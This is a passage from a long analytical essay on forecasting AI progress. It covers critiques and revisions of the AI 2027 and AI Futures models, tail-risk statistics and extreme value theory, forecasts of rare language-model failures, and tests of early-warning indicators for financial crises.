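The formula for those 45 months includes neither the starting horizon nor the horizon a superhuman coder would need. According to titotal, a starting horizon of a nanosecond and a required horizon of a trillion years would still produce a superhuman coder before the end of 2029. A Reddit user cut the starting horizon in the published code from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the most likely arrival date was still in 2026. The 10% affected the forecast more than almost any other number in the model, but the forecasters had given it no range of uncertainty.

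titotal also thought the data far too thin to support the curve. METR had measured few systems, and many different curves fit the measurements about equally well while leading to very different futures. One year of faster growth was weak evidence for this particular curve, because it could also reflect a one-off change to a faster but steady rate.

Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, accepted several of the corrections and paid titotal $500. Fixing one bug that titotal found moved the median date by about nine months. With further corrections, including some from another critic, Lifland's median moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and his probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. Lifland and Kokotajlo agreed that many curves fit the data, and argued that even a flawed model, combined with intuition, was better than intuition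 alone.

They kept the superexponential curve, and Lifland later thought it deserved more than 45%. Their main argument is that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon by definition, so if AI ever reaches that point, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially. They add that long tasks share many skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, so going from 1,000-year tasks to 2,000-year tasks should be easier than going from one-minute tasks to two-minute tasks.

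The first argument seems right, but it doesn't show that the curve had already begun to bend in 2025 or that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before, and the forecast depended on both. An infinite time horizon also doesn't mean infinite capability, because a system only slightly better than people at everything would have one. Part of the explosion in this model therefore comes from the way METR measures capability, and would occur even if AI contributed nothing to research.

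### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project released a replacement, the AI Futures Model. Its inputs include how much compute and how many human researchers a leading AI project will have each year, and both grow more slowly in later years. The model uses these to calculate how fast software efficiency improves, how much of the research AI automates, and when AI reaches several milestones. The most important early milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI that could replace the project's whole coding staff.

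The modellers use the time horizon only to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder would take. They assume a relationship between effective compute and METR's 80% horizon, and they choose the horizon that they think an Automated Coder would need. A parameter called the doubling difficulty growth factor sets whether each doubling of the horizon takes more or less effective compute than the last. Once the required amount of effective compute is set, the research loop determines when the project reaches that amount. After the Automated Coder arrives, the horizon no longer affects the results.

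From then on, the results depend mostly on research taste, which is the skill of setting directions, choosing experiments and learning from them. Faster coding helps less and less, because the project can't run all the experiments it could write. With better taste, the project learns more from each experiment it runs. This stage leads first to an AI with the taste of the best human researcher and finally to superintelligence, an AI much better than the best people at nearly every mental task.

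The modellers represent uncertainty with Monte Carlo simulation. In each run, a computer draws a value for every uncertain parameter from a range, then follows the equations year by year. Thousands of runs give a distribution of dates. The modellers acknowledge that only some of the values are based on data and that the rest are intuitive guesses. They also adjust the results by judgement. Lifland moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for mistakes in the model and for shortages of data, and Kokotajlo moved his from 2029 to 2030.

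These dates are three to five years later than the old model's. About two years of the difference come from assuming that AI speeds up research less before it can fully automate coding. The old model in effect set β to zero, so if AI doubled the amount of research, software would improve twice as fast forever. With a positive β, the same doubling raises the growth rate only temporarily, because improvements get harder to find.

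The fastest takeoffs in the model usually happen when AI's research taste improves faster than ideas become harder to find. To test for this, the modellers assume that after full automation only taste improves, while compute and coding ability stay fixed. With Lifland's median settings, each doubling of AI's contribution to the speed of research would then take 20% longer than the last. But in 38% of his simulations each doubling takes less time than the last, and in 17% it takes at most about 70% as long, which matches the pace in the *AI 2027* forecast. These fast runs combine a large gap in taste between the best and the median researcher, rapid growth of AI taste with effective compute, and a slow increase in the difficulty of finding ideas.

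In the full model, growing compute can also produce a quick takeoff when taste alone would not. Lifland's simulations give a 26% chance that superintelligence follows the Automated Coder within a year, and a 43% chance within three. He raised these to 30% and 60%, partly because the model leaves out automated chip research and production. In January 2026, the modellers corrected their comparison with the *AI 2027* forecast, which made the new model's dates slightly later and its takeoff slightly slower.

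Deriving both stages from one set of equations lets forecasters use evidence about the first to update their forecast of the second. Among the simulations that reach a superhuman coder in 2027, 35% have a takeoff feedback stronger than the central one in *AI 2027*, about twice the share among all simulations. Settings that make automation powerful early tend to keep it powerful later, and the modellers also built in a link between how fast coding and taste improve. Separate forecasts of the date and speed of takeoff would miss this connection. The connection may be wrong, however. Kokotajlo suspects that a late takeoff could also be very fast, because developers would have built up so much compute by then.

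The thin data that titotal complained about are still a problem. METR counts 33 parameters in the AI Futures Model and reports that changing the doubling difficulty growth factor alone could move the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. With Kokotajlo's other settings unchanged, replacing the superexponential curve with an exponential one delays the forecast by five years. METR's own model has eight parameters and does not use the time horizon. It relies on how much AI already speeds up research, but Lifland doubts that anyone can measure that speedup much more precisely. Testing either model against the past is also difficult. METR thinks testing its own model on pre-2026 data is probably not feasible, because AI automated very little research before 2025.

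### New methods and random growth

These models include a great deal of uncertainty, mostly about their parameters. Each simulation draws a set of parameters and then follows a smooth path. Software efficiency improves continuously at a rate that depends on research effort, and the equations have no term for a new training method that makes AI much better within a few months.

ECI growth nearly doubled when reasoning models arrived in 2024. Lifland's median estimate in December 2025 was that AI was making software research only about 10% faster, so the loop can hardly have caused most of that change. His model allows for the change indirectly, through uncertainty about how fast the horizon is now doubling. Kokotajlo thinks the most likely cause was a large increase in reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding successful attempts. He expects the effect to weaken once companies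 can no longer expand this training so quickly.

Kokotajlo also wondered whether forecasters should include some chance each year that a new paradigm changes the slope, which would add a kind of regime switching to the causal model. He expects paradigm shifts to follow soon after automation greatly speeds up research. One could represent this by letting the jump rate λ from the last section rise with the amount of research, but the published model includes neither this nor the yearly chance of a slope change.

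However, the loop can produce something close to a jump. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be much better at improving some parts of training than others, which would cause "growth spurts". Suppose training has two stages that cost the same, and AI makes one of them ten times cheaper. The total cost falls from 2 units to 1.1, so training becomes about 1.8 times as efficient. Even if that stage became free, training would only be twice as efficient. Progress would speed up for a while and then slow down, leaving capability permanently above its old path. A forecaster who saw only the first few months could easily mistake this for a lasting change in slope.

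David Roodman's 2020 model of economic growth shows how randomness could enter the process itself. He fitted it to estimates of the world's total output going back to 10,000 BCE. In plain terms, the equation is:

change in output = s × Y^(1 + B) + δ × Y + random shock

Y is output, and δ is a constant rate of growth or decline. If B is above zero, the first term grows faster than output, so a larger economy grows at a higher rate. The shocks get larger as the economy grows, and they can bring an acceleration forward or delay it by a long time.

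An invented economy with B at 0.5, δ at zero and no shocks starts out growing 0.1% a year and takes 1,000 years to quadruple. Its growth rate has then doubled, so the next quadrupling takes 500 years and the one after that 250. After about 1,940 years it is growing 3.2% a year, and after 2,000 years output is infinite. No special event starts the explosion. A historian living during the first 1,000 years would probably have called slow growth the ordinary regime.

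Roodman's model can therefore produce both millennia of near-stagnation and the Industrial Revolution without treating them as separate regimes. Most historical values fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of its predictions from earlier values. In the model, an eventual explosion is almost certain, with a median date of 2047. Roodman took this as a sign that the world economy is unstable rather than as a literal forecast, since infinite output is physically impossible. He also recognised that income per person in the richest countries has grown steadily for two centuries. His equation does not include AI, and a single series can't show what drives the growth. But because the shocks are part of the process, two economies with identical parameters can begin explosive growth centuries apart, whereas two runs of the AI Futures Model with identical parameters give the same date.

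### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues have tried to measure whether AI research has already reached the point of self-sustaining acceleration. They rewrite the condition that e must exceed β as a product of three numbers:

(return to research) × (extra research effort per ECI point) × (ECI points from better software) > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by that of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both triple every year, so the return is 1. For the last term, they use the finding that multiplying training compute by about 2.7 adds roughly 6.5 points to the ECI, and assume that an equal gain in software efficiency does the same. One more ECI point then has to raise research effort by 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%. Two recent Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, are one point apart, so switching from the older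 to the newer would have to make the company's research 15% more productive.

They estimate that the real gain is about 9% per point. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, together with Anthropic's coding agent, AI did not clearly make engineers more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and between the two releases Anthropic staff reported in a survey that AI made them four times as productive. Spreading that fourfold gain evenly over the 16 points gives the 9% figure. The product of the three numbers is then a little under 0.6, so the loop would fade without more people or compute. Reaching the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain over the same 16 points.

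The fourfold figure is very likely too high, as Cunningham and colleagues say, and it measures only the work people do with AI, not all research effort. Both problems suggest the loop is weaker than calculated. But the 9% gain per point is an average over more than a year, while the condition depends on the gain from the next point. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, each would have added about 19%, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is probably rising.

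The return to research is also uncertain. The assumption that software efficiency triples each year comes from a 2024 study that covered only pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. One later estimate for the whole training process is tenfold a year. Substituting that number alone would roughly double the return and lower the threshold to about 7%, so a gain of 9% per point would be enough for acceleration. Research effort may also have grown faster, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for coding by its own AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

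METR (2026) describes the calculation as very loose and a first draft, and two of the economists who took part say in the same note that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. AI researchers disagree about this too. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025 and found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. Only 25 of the 182 people they invited took part, so the split may not be typical of the field.

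An acceleration might also be limited to certain kinds of tasks. Cunningham and colleagues think AI could become much better at improving algorithms, and at other work that is easy to check, without improving as quickly at the broader tasks that matter to the economy. Software efficiency could then pass the threshold while general capability stayed close to its old trend.

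## The case for keeping ordinary forecasts and tail risk apart

The jump rates and feedback strengths in the last two sections rest largely on judgement, because the record of AI progress contains so few jumps. A forecaster can avoid these guesses by forecasting the trend on the stated condition that it doesn't break, and then assessing the tail with methods designed for it. Some AI forecasters already make conditional trend forecasts of this kind, though they don't defend the practice as a general principle. The arguments for separating the trend from the tail come mostly from statistics, finance and research on forecasting tournaments.

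### A forecast with a stated condition

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, asked what would happen to METR's time horizon if computing power grew more slowly. In their model, the horizon depends on training compute and the quality of algorithms, and better algorithms come from experiments, which also need compute. Because the horizon and OpenAI's compute had both grown at roughly constant rates up to 2025, they could derive a simple rule:

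future horizon growth = future compute growth × (past horizon growth ÷ past compute growth)

If compute growth halved, a horizon that had doubled every seven months would double every 14 months. OpenAI's spending projections imply that its compute will grow more slowly from about 2028. Under those projections, a one-month horizon at 50% success would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% success, it would arrive seven years later than the simple trend suggests.

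The model leaves out research labour, both human and AI. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out a software-only singularity, which is much the same as the self-sustaining acceleration of the last section. Their forecast is conditional on no such singularity and could hold only until one began. They don't estimate how likely one is, so they supply one conditional term of the introduction's formula and none of the regime probabilities.

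The condition keeps the forecast simple enough to check. The model predicts that, among systems built with the same algorithms, horizon plotted against training compute on logarithmic scales forms a straight line. In two families of openly available models, a single slope explained about 91% of the variation that remained after allowing for differences between families and benchmarks, although the line flattened somewhat at the top. Adding human researchers to the model changed little, since halving compute growth would then cut horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. Neither check required estimating the probability of an explosion. The assumption that the past growth rate was constant is weaker, because growth may have sped up since 2024.

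### What quiet years can show

Suppose jumps arrive at random at a constant average rate, and a series has run for ten years without one. The chance of this is 14% if jumps come once every five years on average, 37% if they come once a decade, and 61% if they come once every 20 years, so ten years without a jump do little to distinguish between these rates. Monthly readings would give a much better estimate of the trend and its scatter but would add almost nothing about the jump rate, because there would still be only ten years in which a jump could have happened.

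An integrated model thus combines numbers of very different quality. In the earlier ECI example, adding invented jumps raised the expected yearly gain from 15 points to 17. Someone who got the jump rate wrong would also get the expected gain wrong, even if their estimate of the ordinary trend was perfect. With separate models, a bad guess about jumps does not affect the ordinary forecast, but the forecaster has to state in advance what would count as a break.

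Waiting for more data may not help either. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020) made this argument in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when some scientists wanted better evidence before governments acted. They argued that more observations of ordinary events don't guarantee any knowledge of extreme ones, and that by the time an extreme event provides evidence, it is often too late to intervene. They also noted that past data can mislead when the process that produces it changes. For example, more global travel makes the historical gaps between pandemics a poor guide to present risk.

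### Dragon kings

Ordinary data would be even less informative if extreme events had different causes. Many kinds of event roughly follow a power law, in which doubling an event's size always divides its frequency by the same factor. On the usual interpretation, the largest events start in the same way as smaller ones. *Prediction* (2010) gives the example of a great earthquake, which on this view is a small earthquake that did not stop growing. Nobody could predict it, because nothing would distinguish it from other small earthquakes at the start.

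The physicist Didier Sornette disagreed. In *Dragon-Kings, Black Swans and the Prediction of Crises* (2009), he argued that some of the largest events are "dragon-kings", outliers produced by mechanisms that can't be seen in the smaller events. He associated them with tipping points, and his examples included stock market crashes, epileptic seizures and the failure of materials under stress. *Dragon-kings* (2012) explains the word "king" in the name. In some countries, private fortunes follow a power law, but the king is many times richer than that law would predict for the richest person.

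A dragon king is hard to tell from an unusually large draw from the ordinary distribution. Janczura and Weron (2011), in *Black swans or dragon kings?*, developed a statistical test for this and applied it to natural disasters, financial crashes and spikes in electricity prices. The review *Power laws and Self-Organized Criticality in Theory and Nature* (2013) reports evidence of dragon kings in many fields, but describes it as inconclusive in several cases and notes that researchers still disagreed about earthquakes.

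The blogger Matt Runchey has applied the idea to AI. Runchey, in *Not Sigmoids, Not Exponentials*, suggests that a transformative event might come from a mechanism that is absent from the current trend, in which case no curve fitted to the trend could predict it. He proposes trying the formula that Sornette uses for financial bubbles:

H(t) = A + B(T − t)^m + D(T − t)^m × cos(ω log(T − t) + φ)

In Runchey's version, H is the logarithm of METR's time horizon and T is the date of a change of regime. If m is 1 and D is zero, H follows a straight line, which is METR's exponential trend. If m is between 0 and 1, growth gets steeper as T approaches. The last term adds bursts and pauses that come closer and closer together.

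Runchey likes the formula because a forecaster who uses it has to name a date and a pattern that could turn out to be wrong. He does not fit it himself, and he thinks METR's series is too short to estimate the formula's seven parameters. He also misreads T as the date when the horizon stops being finite. With m between 0 and 1, the horizon is still finite at T, and only its growth rate becomes infinite.

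Taleb and Sornette both give reasons to distrust an ordinary forecast about extremes, but they point to different remedies. If extremes belong to the same power law as smaller events, forecasters can estimate how common huge events are from how common moderately large ones are, but there may be no warning of any particular huge event. If extremes are dragon kings, which come from a separate mechanism, that extrapolation fails, but the mechanism may produce warning signs. Watching for warning signs is therefore most promising if Sornette is right. Neither view rules out an integrated model, which could include a second population of events.

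### The chance of an event and its size

Many forecasts answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether a loss will exceed a billion dollars this year. *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs* (Taleb, 2019) describes a trader who says that the market will probably rise while holding a position that profits if it falls. His position is consistent with his forecast. If the market has a 90% chance of rising 1% and a 10% chance of falling 20%, it will probably rise, but on average it will fall 1.1%.

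The gap between the two quantities can be much larger when the distribution has a fat tail, meaning one that shrinks as slowly as a power law. For a Pareto distribution, the standard example, the chance of exceeding x is:

P(X > x) = (L ÷ x)^α

Here L is the smallest possible value, and α is the tail exponent. A smaller α means a fatter tail. To find the average size of the events above a threshold K, one can start with K itself and add the average amount by which they exceed it. For the Pareto distribution, that amount is K ÷ (α − 1), which gives:

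average outcome above K = K + K ÷ (α − 1) = K × α ÷ (α − 1)

If outcomes above a threshold K follow a power law with tail exponent α, their average is αK/(α − 1), provided α is greater than 1. The average is 2K when α is 2 and 6K when α is 1.2. If outcomes instead follow a bell curve with a mean of zero, the average outcome beyond three standard deviations is only about 9% above that threshold.

In the table, a forecaster correctly gives a 1% yearly chance to a loss above $10 billion.

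| Tail exponent | Average loss above the threshold | Expected yearly loss from such events |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | $15 billion | $150 million |
| 2 | $20 billion | $200 million |
| 1.2 | $60 billion | $600 million |
| 1 or less | infinite | infinite |

The 1% forecast is equally good in every row, but someone deciding how much to spend on prevention would need to know which row applies. The chance of the event and the expected loss can even move in opposite directions. If the chance fell from 1% to 0.5% while the exponent fell from 2 to 1.2, the expected yearly loss would rise from $200 million to $300 million.

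Taleb and Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, once agreed on much of this. In *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure* (2013), they wrote that yes-or-no bets poorly capture most real exposures. They later fell out over what this implied for forecasting tournaments.

Tetlock's research group had won tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community, partly by identifying unusually accurate people, whom it called superforecasters. In their 2020 paper, Taleb and colleagues called the use of such tournaments to assess tails a "masquerade". They recommended extreme value theory, the statistics of very large values, and warned against forecasting averages at all when the tail is fat enough. With a tail exponent of 1 or less, the true average is infinite, so the average of a sample never converges. With an exponent of about 1.13, estimating the average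 as reliably as 30 observations do for a bell curve would take 10^14 observations. Their rule of thumb, which Cirillo repeated in his part of the survey *Forecasting* (2020), was that anything with an exponent of 2.5 or less is unforecastable in practice. For systemic risks that multiply, as infections do, Taleb and colleagues wanted evidence of no harm before anyone accepted the risk.

Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, in *False Dichotomy Alert*, replied that the superforecasting programme had never tried to measure tails. It aimed to help intelligence analysts with questions that would soon have an answer, and the organisers chose events with a chance of roughly 10% to 90%. On more than 400 such questions over four years, its Brier scores were 25% to 70% lower than those of several competitors, including a prediction market of analysts with classified information. (The Brier score is the average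 squared gap between the probability given and the result, counted as 1 or 0, so lower is better.)

Tetlock and colleagues considered the two programmes complementary, because accuracy is different from caution. In their rough illustration, ordinary forecasters who catch 84% of real threats also raise false alarms in 67% of the cases where there is no threat. Superforecasters can catch the same share with false alarms in 50% of those cases. Better forecasting improves the trade-off, but policymakers must still make a value judgement about how many false alarms to tolerate. Taleb's side wants them to tolerate many more when the risk is systemic.

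Tetlock and colleagues also asked how anyone could justify such extreme caution without tacitly judging probabilities. Taleb's side had admitted that some risk claims are frivolous, and someone has to separate those from the serious ones. Otherwise, Tetlock and colleagues argued, a vocal group with a worst-case story could block any technology, such as genetically modified crops or the Large Hadron Collider. They acknowledged that the benefits of their own methods probably shrink toward zero as events get rarer, and that nobody had tested at what point that happens.

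In their reply, Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, denied that the programmes were complementary and said that the 2013 paper had meant the exact opposite. They separated the expected impact of outcomes above K, which they called G, into two parts. If the impact of an outcome is simply its size:

G = K × P(X > K) + (sum of P(X > x) over all x above K)

The integral is the sum of two parts. The first is the probability of an event multiplied by the impact at the threshold, and the second is what that calculation misses. In the Pareto case, the second part equals the first when the exponent is 2 and is five times as large when the exponent is 1.2. They concluded that skill at predicting the probability provides no information about G. They also asked whether changing the estimated chance of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17% would matter in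 practice.

A small error in a probability can become a large error in the size of event that has that probability. If a forecaster's probabilities are twice as high as they should be, the event size matched to a given probability will be about 1.4 times the correct size when the tail exponent is 2, 1.8 times when it is 1.2, and four times when it is 0.5.

Taleb and colleagues are right that a tournament probability doesn't measure the size of a tail, but "no information" is too strong. In the Pareto case, the expected impact G is the probability multiplied by K × α ÷ (α − 1), so for a given exponent, getting the probability wrong by half makes the expected impact wrong by half too. A forecaster could supply the probability and extreme value theory could supply the exponent, which is close to what Tetlock's side means by "complementary". Tetlock's side admits it is unclear whether superforecasters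 can supply a good probability for a very rare event. Tetlock's side seems to have the better argument about caution, because even classifying a technology as a systemic, multiplying risk requires a judgement about how likely it is to be one, and the reply doesn't explain how to avoid that judgement.

How far this applies to AI depends partly on the scale used to measure progress. Taleb and colleagues showed that modest uncertainty about a growth rate can produce a fat tail in whatever is growing. Suppose the natural logarithm of METR's horizon grows faster than its trend by an uncertain rate, which follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.25 a year. After t years, the ratio of the horizon to its trend has a power-law tail with an exponent of 4 ÷ t. The exponent is 2 after two years and 1 after four, when the average ratio becomes infinite. The logarithm of the horizon, which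 behaves much like the ECI, still has a finite average and a fairly thin tail. If harm grows in proportion to the horizon, a forecast in ECI points can therefore be manageable while a forecast of harm is not.

### Extreme value theory

When the size of extremes matters, extreme value theory estimates it from the largest observations alone. The Netherlands uses it to decide how high to build its dikes, because the average sea level is of little use for that. The threshold methods mentioned earlier use only the amounts by which observations exceed a high threshold u. For a wide range of distributions, these excesses come closer to the generalised Pareto distribution as the threshold rises:

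P(X > u + y, given X > u) = (1 + ξ × y ÷ s)^(−1 ÷ ξ)

Here y is the excess, s sets its scale, and ξ is the shape, which controls how slowly the tail shrinks. If ξ is positive, the far tail is a power law with exponent 1 ÷ ξ. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−y ÷ s), an exponential tail. If ξ is negative, the distribution has a maximum. The table uses s = 5 and gives the chances for an observation already above the threshold.

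| Shape ξ | Excess above 10 | Excess above 40 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 6% | impossible |
| 0 | 14% | 0.03% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 4% |

The overall chance is the chance in the table multiplied by the share of observations above the threshold u. If 2% of observations exceed u, the 4% in the last row becomes 0.08%.

The three shapes differ only moderately just above the threshold but enormously further out, so estimates of the most extreme outcomes depend heavily on ξ. The threshold is hard to choose because setting it too low includes ordinary observations that may not resemble the tail, while setting it too high leaves too few observations to estimate ξ well. Out of 1,000 observations, a threshold at the top 5% leaves 50 and one at the top 1% leaves ten. If the true ξ is 0.5, the standard error is about 0.2 with 50 observations and nearly 0.5 with ten, so ten observations are barely enough to distinguish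 a power law from an exponential tail. Analysts usually try several thresholds and look for a range in which the estimate of ξ stays roughly constant.

The method also assumes that events more extreme than any on record follow the same pattern as the recorded extremes, but a dragon king would break that pattern. For jumps in AI capability, the lack of data is a more immediate problem, because no one has even ten clear examples.

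### Quantile regression

Users of ordinary forecasts and users of tail forecasts also tolerate different errors. A company planning a data centre may lose about as much from a forecast that is ten points too high as from one that is ten points too low. Someone guarding against a rare disaster would usually accept several false alarms to avoid one missed event. Ordinary regression penalises misses in both directions equally and estimates the average outcome. Quantile regression can instead estimate, for example, the level below which the outcome should fall only 5% of the time.

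Quantile regression fits a line to a chosen percentile of the outcomes by penalizing errors above and below the line differently. For the 5% level, the penalty is 0.95 for each unit an outcome falls below the line and 0.05 for each unit it lies above. Suppose five of 100 outcomes lie below a flat line and 95 lie above it. Raising the line slightly increases the penalty for the five at a rate of 5 × 0.95 = 4.75 and reduces it for the others at a rate of 95 × 0.05 = 4.75. These changes cancel, so the best line leaves 5% of the outcomes below it. A forecaster interested in sudden AI gains would swap the two penalties to estimate the 95% level. The line can also depend on other measurements, including ones that affect extreme outcomes but have little effect on the average.

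De Nicolò and Lucchetta (2016), in *Forecasting Tail Risks*, compared the two approaches on monthly US data from 1973 to 2014. They forecast the worst 5% and 10% of outcomes for five measures of the economy and the financial system, three, six and 12 months ahead. Autoregressive models forecast each measure's average and spread from its own past, then found the tail by assuming a bell curve. Quantile projections estimated the tail directly by quantile regression. The best versions of both also used a few factors that summarised 164 economic series. De Nicolò and Lucchetta refitted every model as they moved through the years, which gave more than 360 forecasts per model at each horizon.

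They scored the forecasts with the same lopsided penalty. The table shows the quantile projections' score divided by the autoregressive models' score for the worst 5% of outcomes, so a figure below 1 means the quantile projections did better.

| Measure | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial production | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| Employment | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| Banks' distance from insolvency | 1.04 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
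| Other companies' distance from insolvency | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Financial conditions | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.68 |

The quantile projections did clearly better on every measure except the one for banks, where the difference was not significant. The autoregressive forecasts understated tail risk almost everywhere, often by a wide margin, and got worse in the period that included the 2007–2009 financial crisis. For about three-quarters of the quantile projections' 5% forecasts, both overall and in the crisis period, outcomes fell below the predicted level no more often than they should have.

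These results favour fitting the tail separately, but they are weaker evidence against integrated models than they might seem. The losing models assumed a bell curve, and De Nicolò and Lucchetta didn't test a model with jumps or switching regimes. Some of the losing models let the scatter change over time, but that alone didn't fix the problem. The worst 5% of months is also a fairly mild tail, with about 18 expected cases among 369 forecasts. A yearly AI series would take centuries to provide that many cases.

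### Rare failures of language models

AI developers do have plenty of data on one kind of tail event, rare failures of language models. A test before release might cover a thousand queries, but a widely used model receives billions a day, so a failure too rare to appear in the test may still occur in use. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses extreme value theory to predict such failures.

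The method starts with the probability that a given query produces the unwanted behaviour, which can be estimated even if the model's first answer is harmless. It then converts each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and uses the ten highest scores in the test. Extreme value theory suggests that, as the score rises, the logarithm of the share of queries above it should fall roughly in a straight line, which corresponds to an exponential tail with a shape parameter of zero. Extending the line gives the probability to expect from the worst query in a much larger set.

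For example, suppose the worst query in 100 has a 10^−4 probability of producing the behaviour, and the worst in 1,000 has a 10^−3 probability. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, and if the trend follows a straight line, it shrinks by a quarter again with every further tenfold increase in the number of queries. The worst query in 10,000 would then have a probability of 10^−2.25, or 0.6%, and the worst in 100,000 a probability of about 2%.

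Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances, using 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the worst among 10,000 to 90,000. They compared the tail method with fitting a bell curve to all the scores, which is a fairly direct test of whether to fit the tail separately. The tail method was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It underestimated the true value 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve. The tail method was still far from precise, with an average error on a logarithmic scale equivalent to a factor of about 50, compared with about 250 for the bell curve.

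*Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) examines when the method works. It finds that the method tends to overestimate the worst case, which is the safer error and is consistent with the results of Jones and colleagues. But the method can underestimate the worst case when the larger set contains a rare type of query that the test missed. In one experiment, an AI system had to cross a grid, and about one layout in 700 was full of traps. A test set had an 86% chance of containing no such layout, while the larger set had about a 95% chance of containing at least one. A line fitted to the easy layouts is of little use for predicting results on the hard ones, which is the dragon-king problem on a small scale.

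Their remedy is to train the system so that its failures are easier to forecast. For a small language model that had to keep a password secret, this training cut the squared forecast error for the worst query about 60-fold and made the model far less likely to reveal the password. Both experiments were small and used artificial mixtures of easy and hard cases. In a million real chat conversations, Schwarzer and Niekum found that the shape of the tail varied greatly with the behaviour they measured and the size of the test, so a method that works for one kind of failure may not work for another.

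Both papers forecast failures at a larger scale of deployment, not jumps in capability over time. In their setting, the AI system stays the same and only the number of queries grows, so a developer can draw thousands of examples from one distribution. Someone forecasting jumps has only a few successive systems to learn from, and these may not share a distribution.

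## Early-warning indicators and how they are tested

The methods in the last section estimate how common or how large extreme events are, but not when one is coming. A forecaster who assumes that ordinary progress will continue also needs a warning when that assumption stops holding. Economists have built early-warning indicators for financial crises since the 1990s, and they have enough past crises to test them against. AI forecasters lack such a record, so the case for their indicators rests mostly on simulations and arguments.

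### Alarms for financial crises

An alarm needs an indicator, a threshold above which the indicator counts as a warning, and a lead time within which the event should follow. Lo Duca and Peltonen (2010), in *Macro-Financial Vulnerabilities and Future Financial Stress*, tested many combinations on 28 economies between 1990 and 2009. To define the event, they combined five market measures for each country, such as swings in share prices and interest rates, into an index of financial stress and treated the top tenth of its values as extreme. A warning was correct if extreme stress began within six quarters. They included episodes that did no wider economic damage, since government action might have prevented that damage.

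Their best single indicator was the value of the stock market relative to GDP, averaged over four large economies and compared with its trend. With a threshold at the 55th percentile, it gave a warning in 77% of the quarters that preceded extreme stress, but slightly more than half of all its warnings were false. Raising a threshold reduces false alarms at the price of more missed events. To choose between thresholds, Lo Duca and Peltonen used a loss function:

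loss = µ × (share of pre-event quarters missed) + (1 − µ) × (share of quiet quarters with a false alarm)

Here µ is the weight a policymaker puts on missed events, from 0 to 1. Without an indicator, a policymaker could either never warn, for a loss of µ, or always warn, for a loss of 1 − µ. An alarm's usefulness is the smaller of these two losses minus the alarm's own loss. Lo Duca and Peltonen set µ at 0.5 and chose the threshold with the highest usefulness.

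They then combined several indicators in a logit model, which estimates the probability of an event:

P(event within six quarters) = σ(a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

The x's are indicators such as credit growth, share prices and inflation, at home and abroad. Past data determine the weights b, and σ is the logistic function again. Some of the x's are products of two indicators, so rapid credit growth can count for more when debt is already high. The alarm goes off when the probability passes a threshold.

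The real test was on quarters the model had not yet seen. Lo Duca and Peltonen moved through the period from spring 2005 to spring 2007, refitting the model each quarter with only the data available by then. Their published percentages imply these counts, where each unit is one quarter in one country:

| | Extreme stress followed | No extreme stress followed |
|---|---|---|
| **Alarm** | 73 | 78 |
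| **No alarm** | 14 | 85 |

On new data, the model caught 84% of the quarters that preceded extreme stress, compared with 81% on the data used to fit it. But the share of quiet quarters with false alarms tripled, from 16% to 48%, and the share of alarms that were correct fell from 66% to 48%. Extreme stress followed 35% of all quarters in the test, so an alarm raised the estimated chance of it only from 35% to 48%.

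With µ at 0.5, the alarm's usefulness is 0.18, compared with 0.5 for a perfect alarm. A policymaker with µ below about 0.36 would do better never to give a warning than to use this alarm, and one with µ above about 0.76 would do better always to give one. Either policymaker would need a different threshold.

Even this modest success somewhat overstates how well the indicators predict crises. The 87 quarters that preceded extreme stress nearly all led up to the same global crisis, so they are far from independent tests. Lo Duca and Peltonen also chose their indicators after that crisis, partly because an analysis that included it had shown that global conditions mattered. Still, the alarm for the United States went off in the second quarter of 2006, six quarters before extreme stress began there.

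Beutel, List and von Schweinitz (2018), in *An evaluation of early warning models for systemic banking crises*, used a longer record, with 22 banking crises in 15 advanced economies since 1970. They predicted whether a crisis would begin five to 12 quarters later, which would give the authorities more than a year to act. This long lead time limits the data available to fit a model, because a quarter can be used only once its outcome is known. A forecast made at the start of 2006 could generally use data only up to the start of 2003.

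Beutel and colleagues compared a logit model for predicting crises with four machine learning methods, including random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than ignoring the model, the random forest scored 0.99 on the data used to fit it, while the logit model scored 0.51. On later data, the logit model beat all four machine learning methods, which often did worse than a naive rule. Beutel and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, in which a flexible method mistakes chance features of a few past crises for general rules. There are even fewer sudden jumps in AI capability to learn from, so a warning model that fits them almost perfectly would deserve suspicion.

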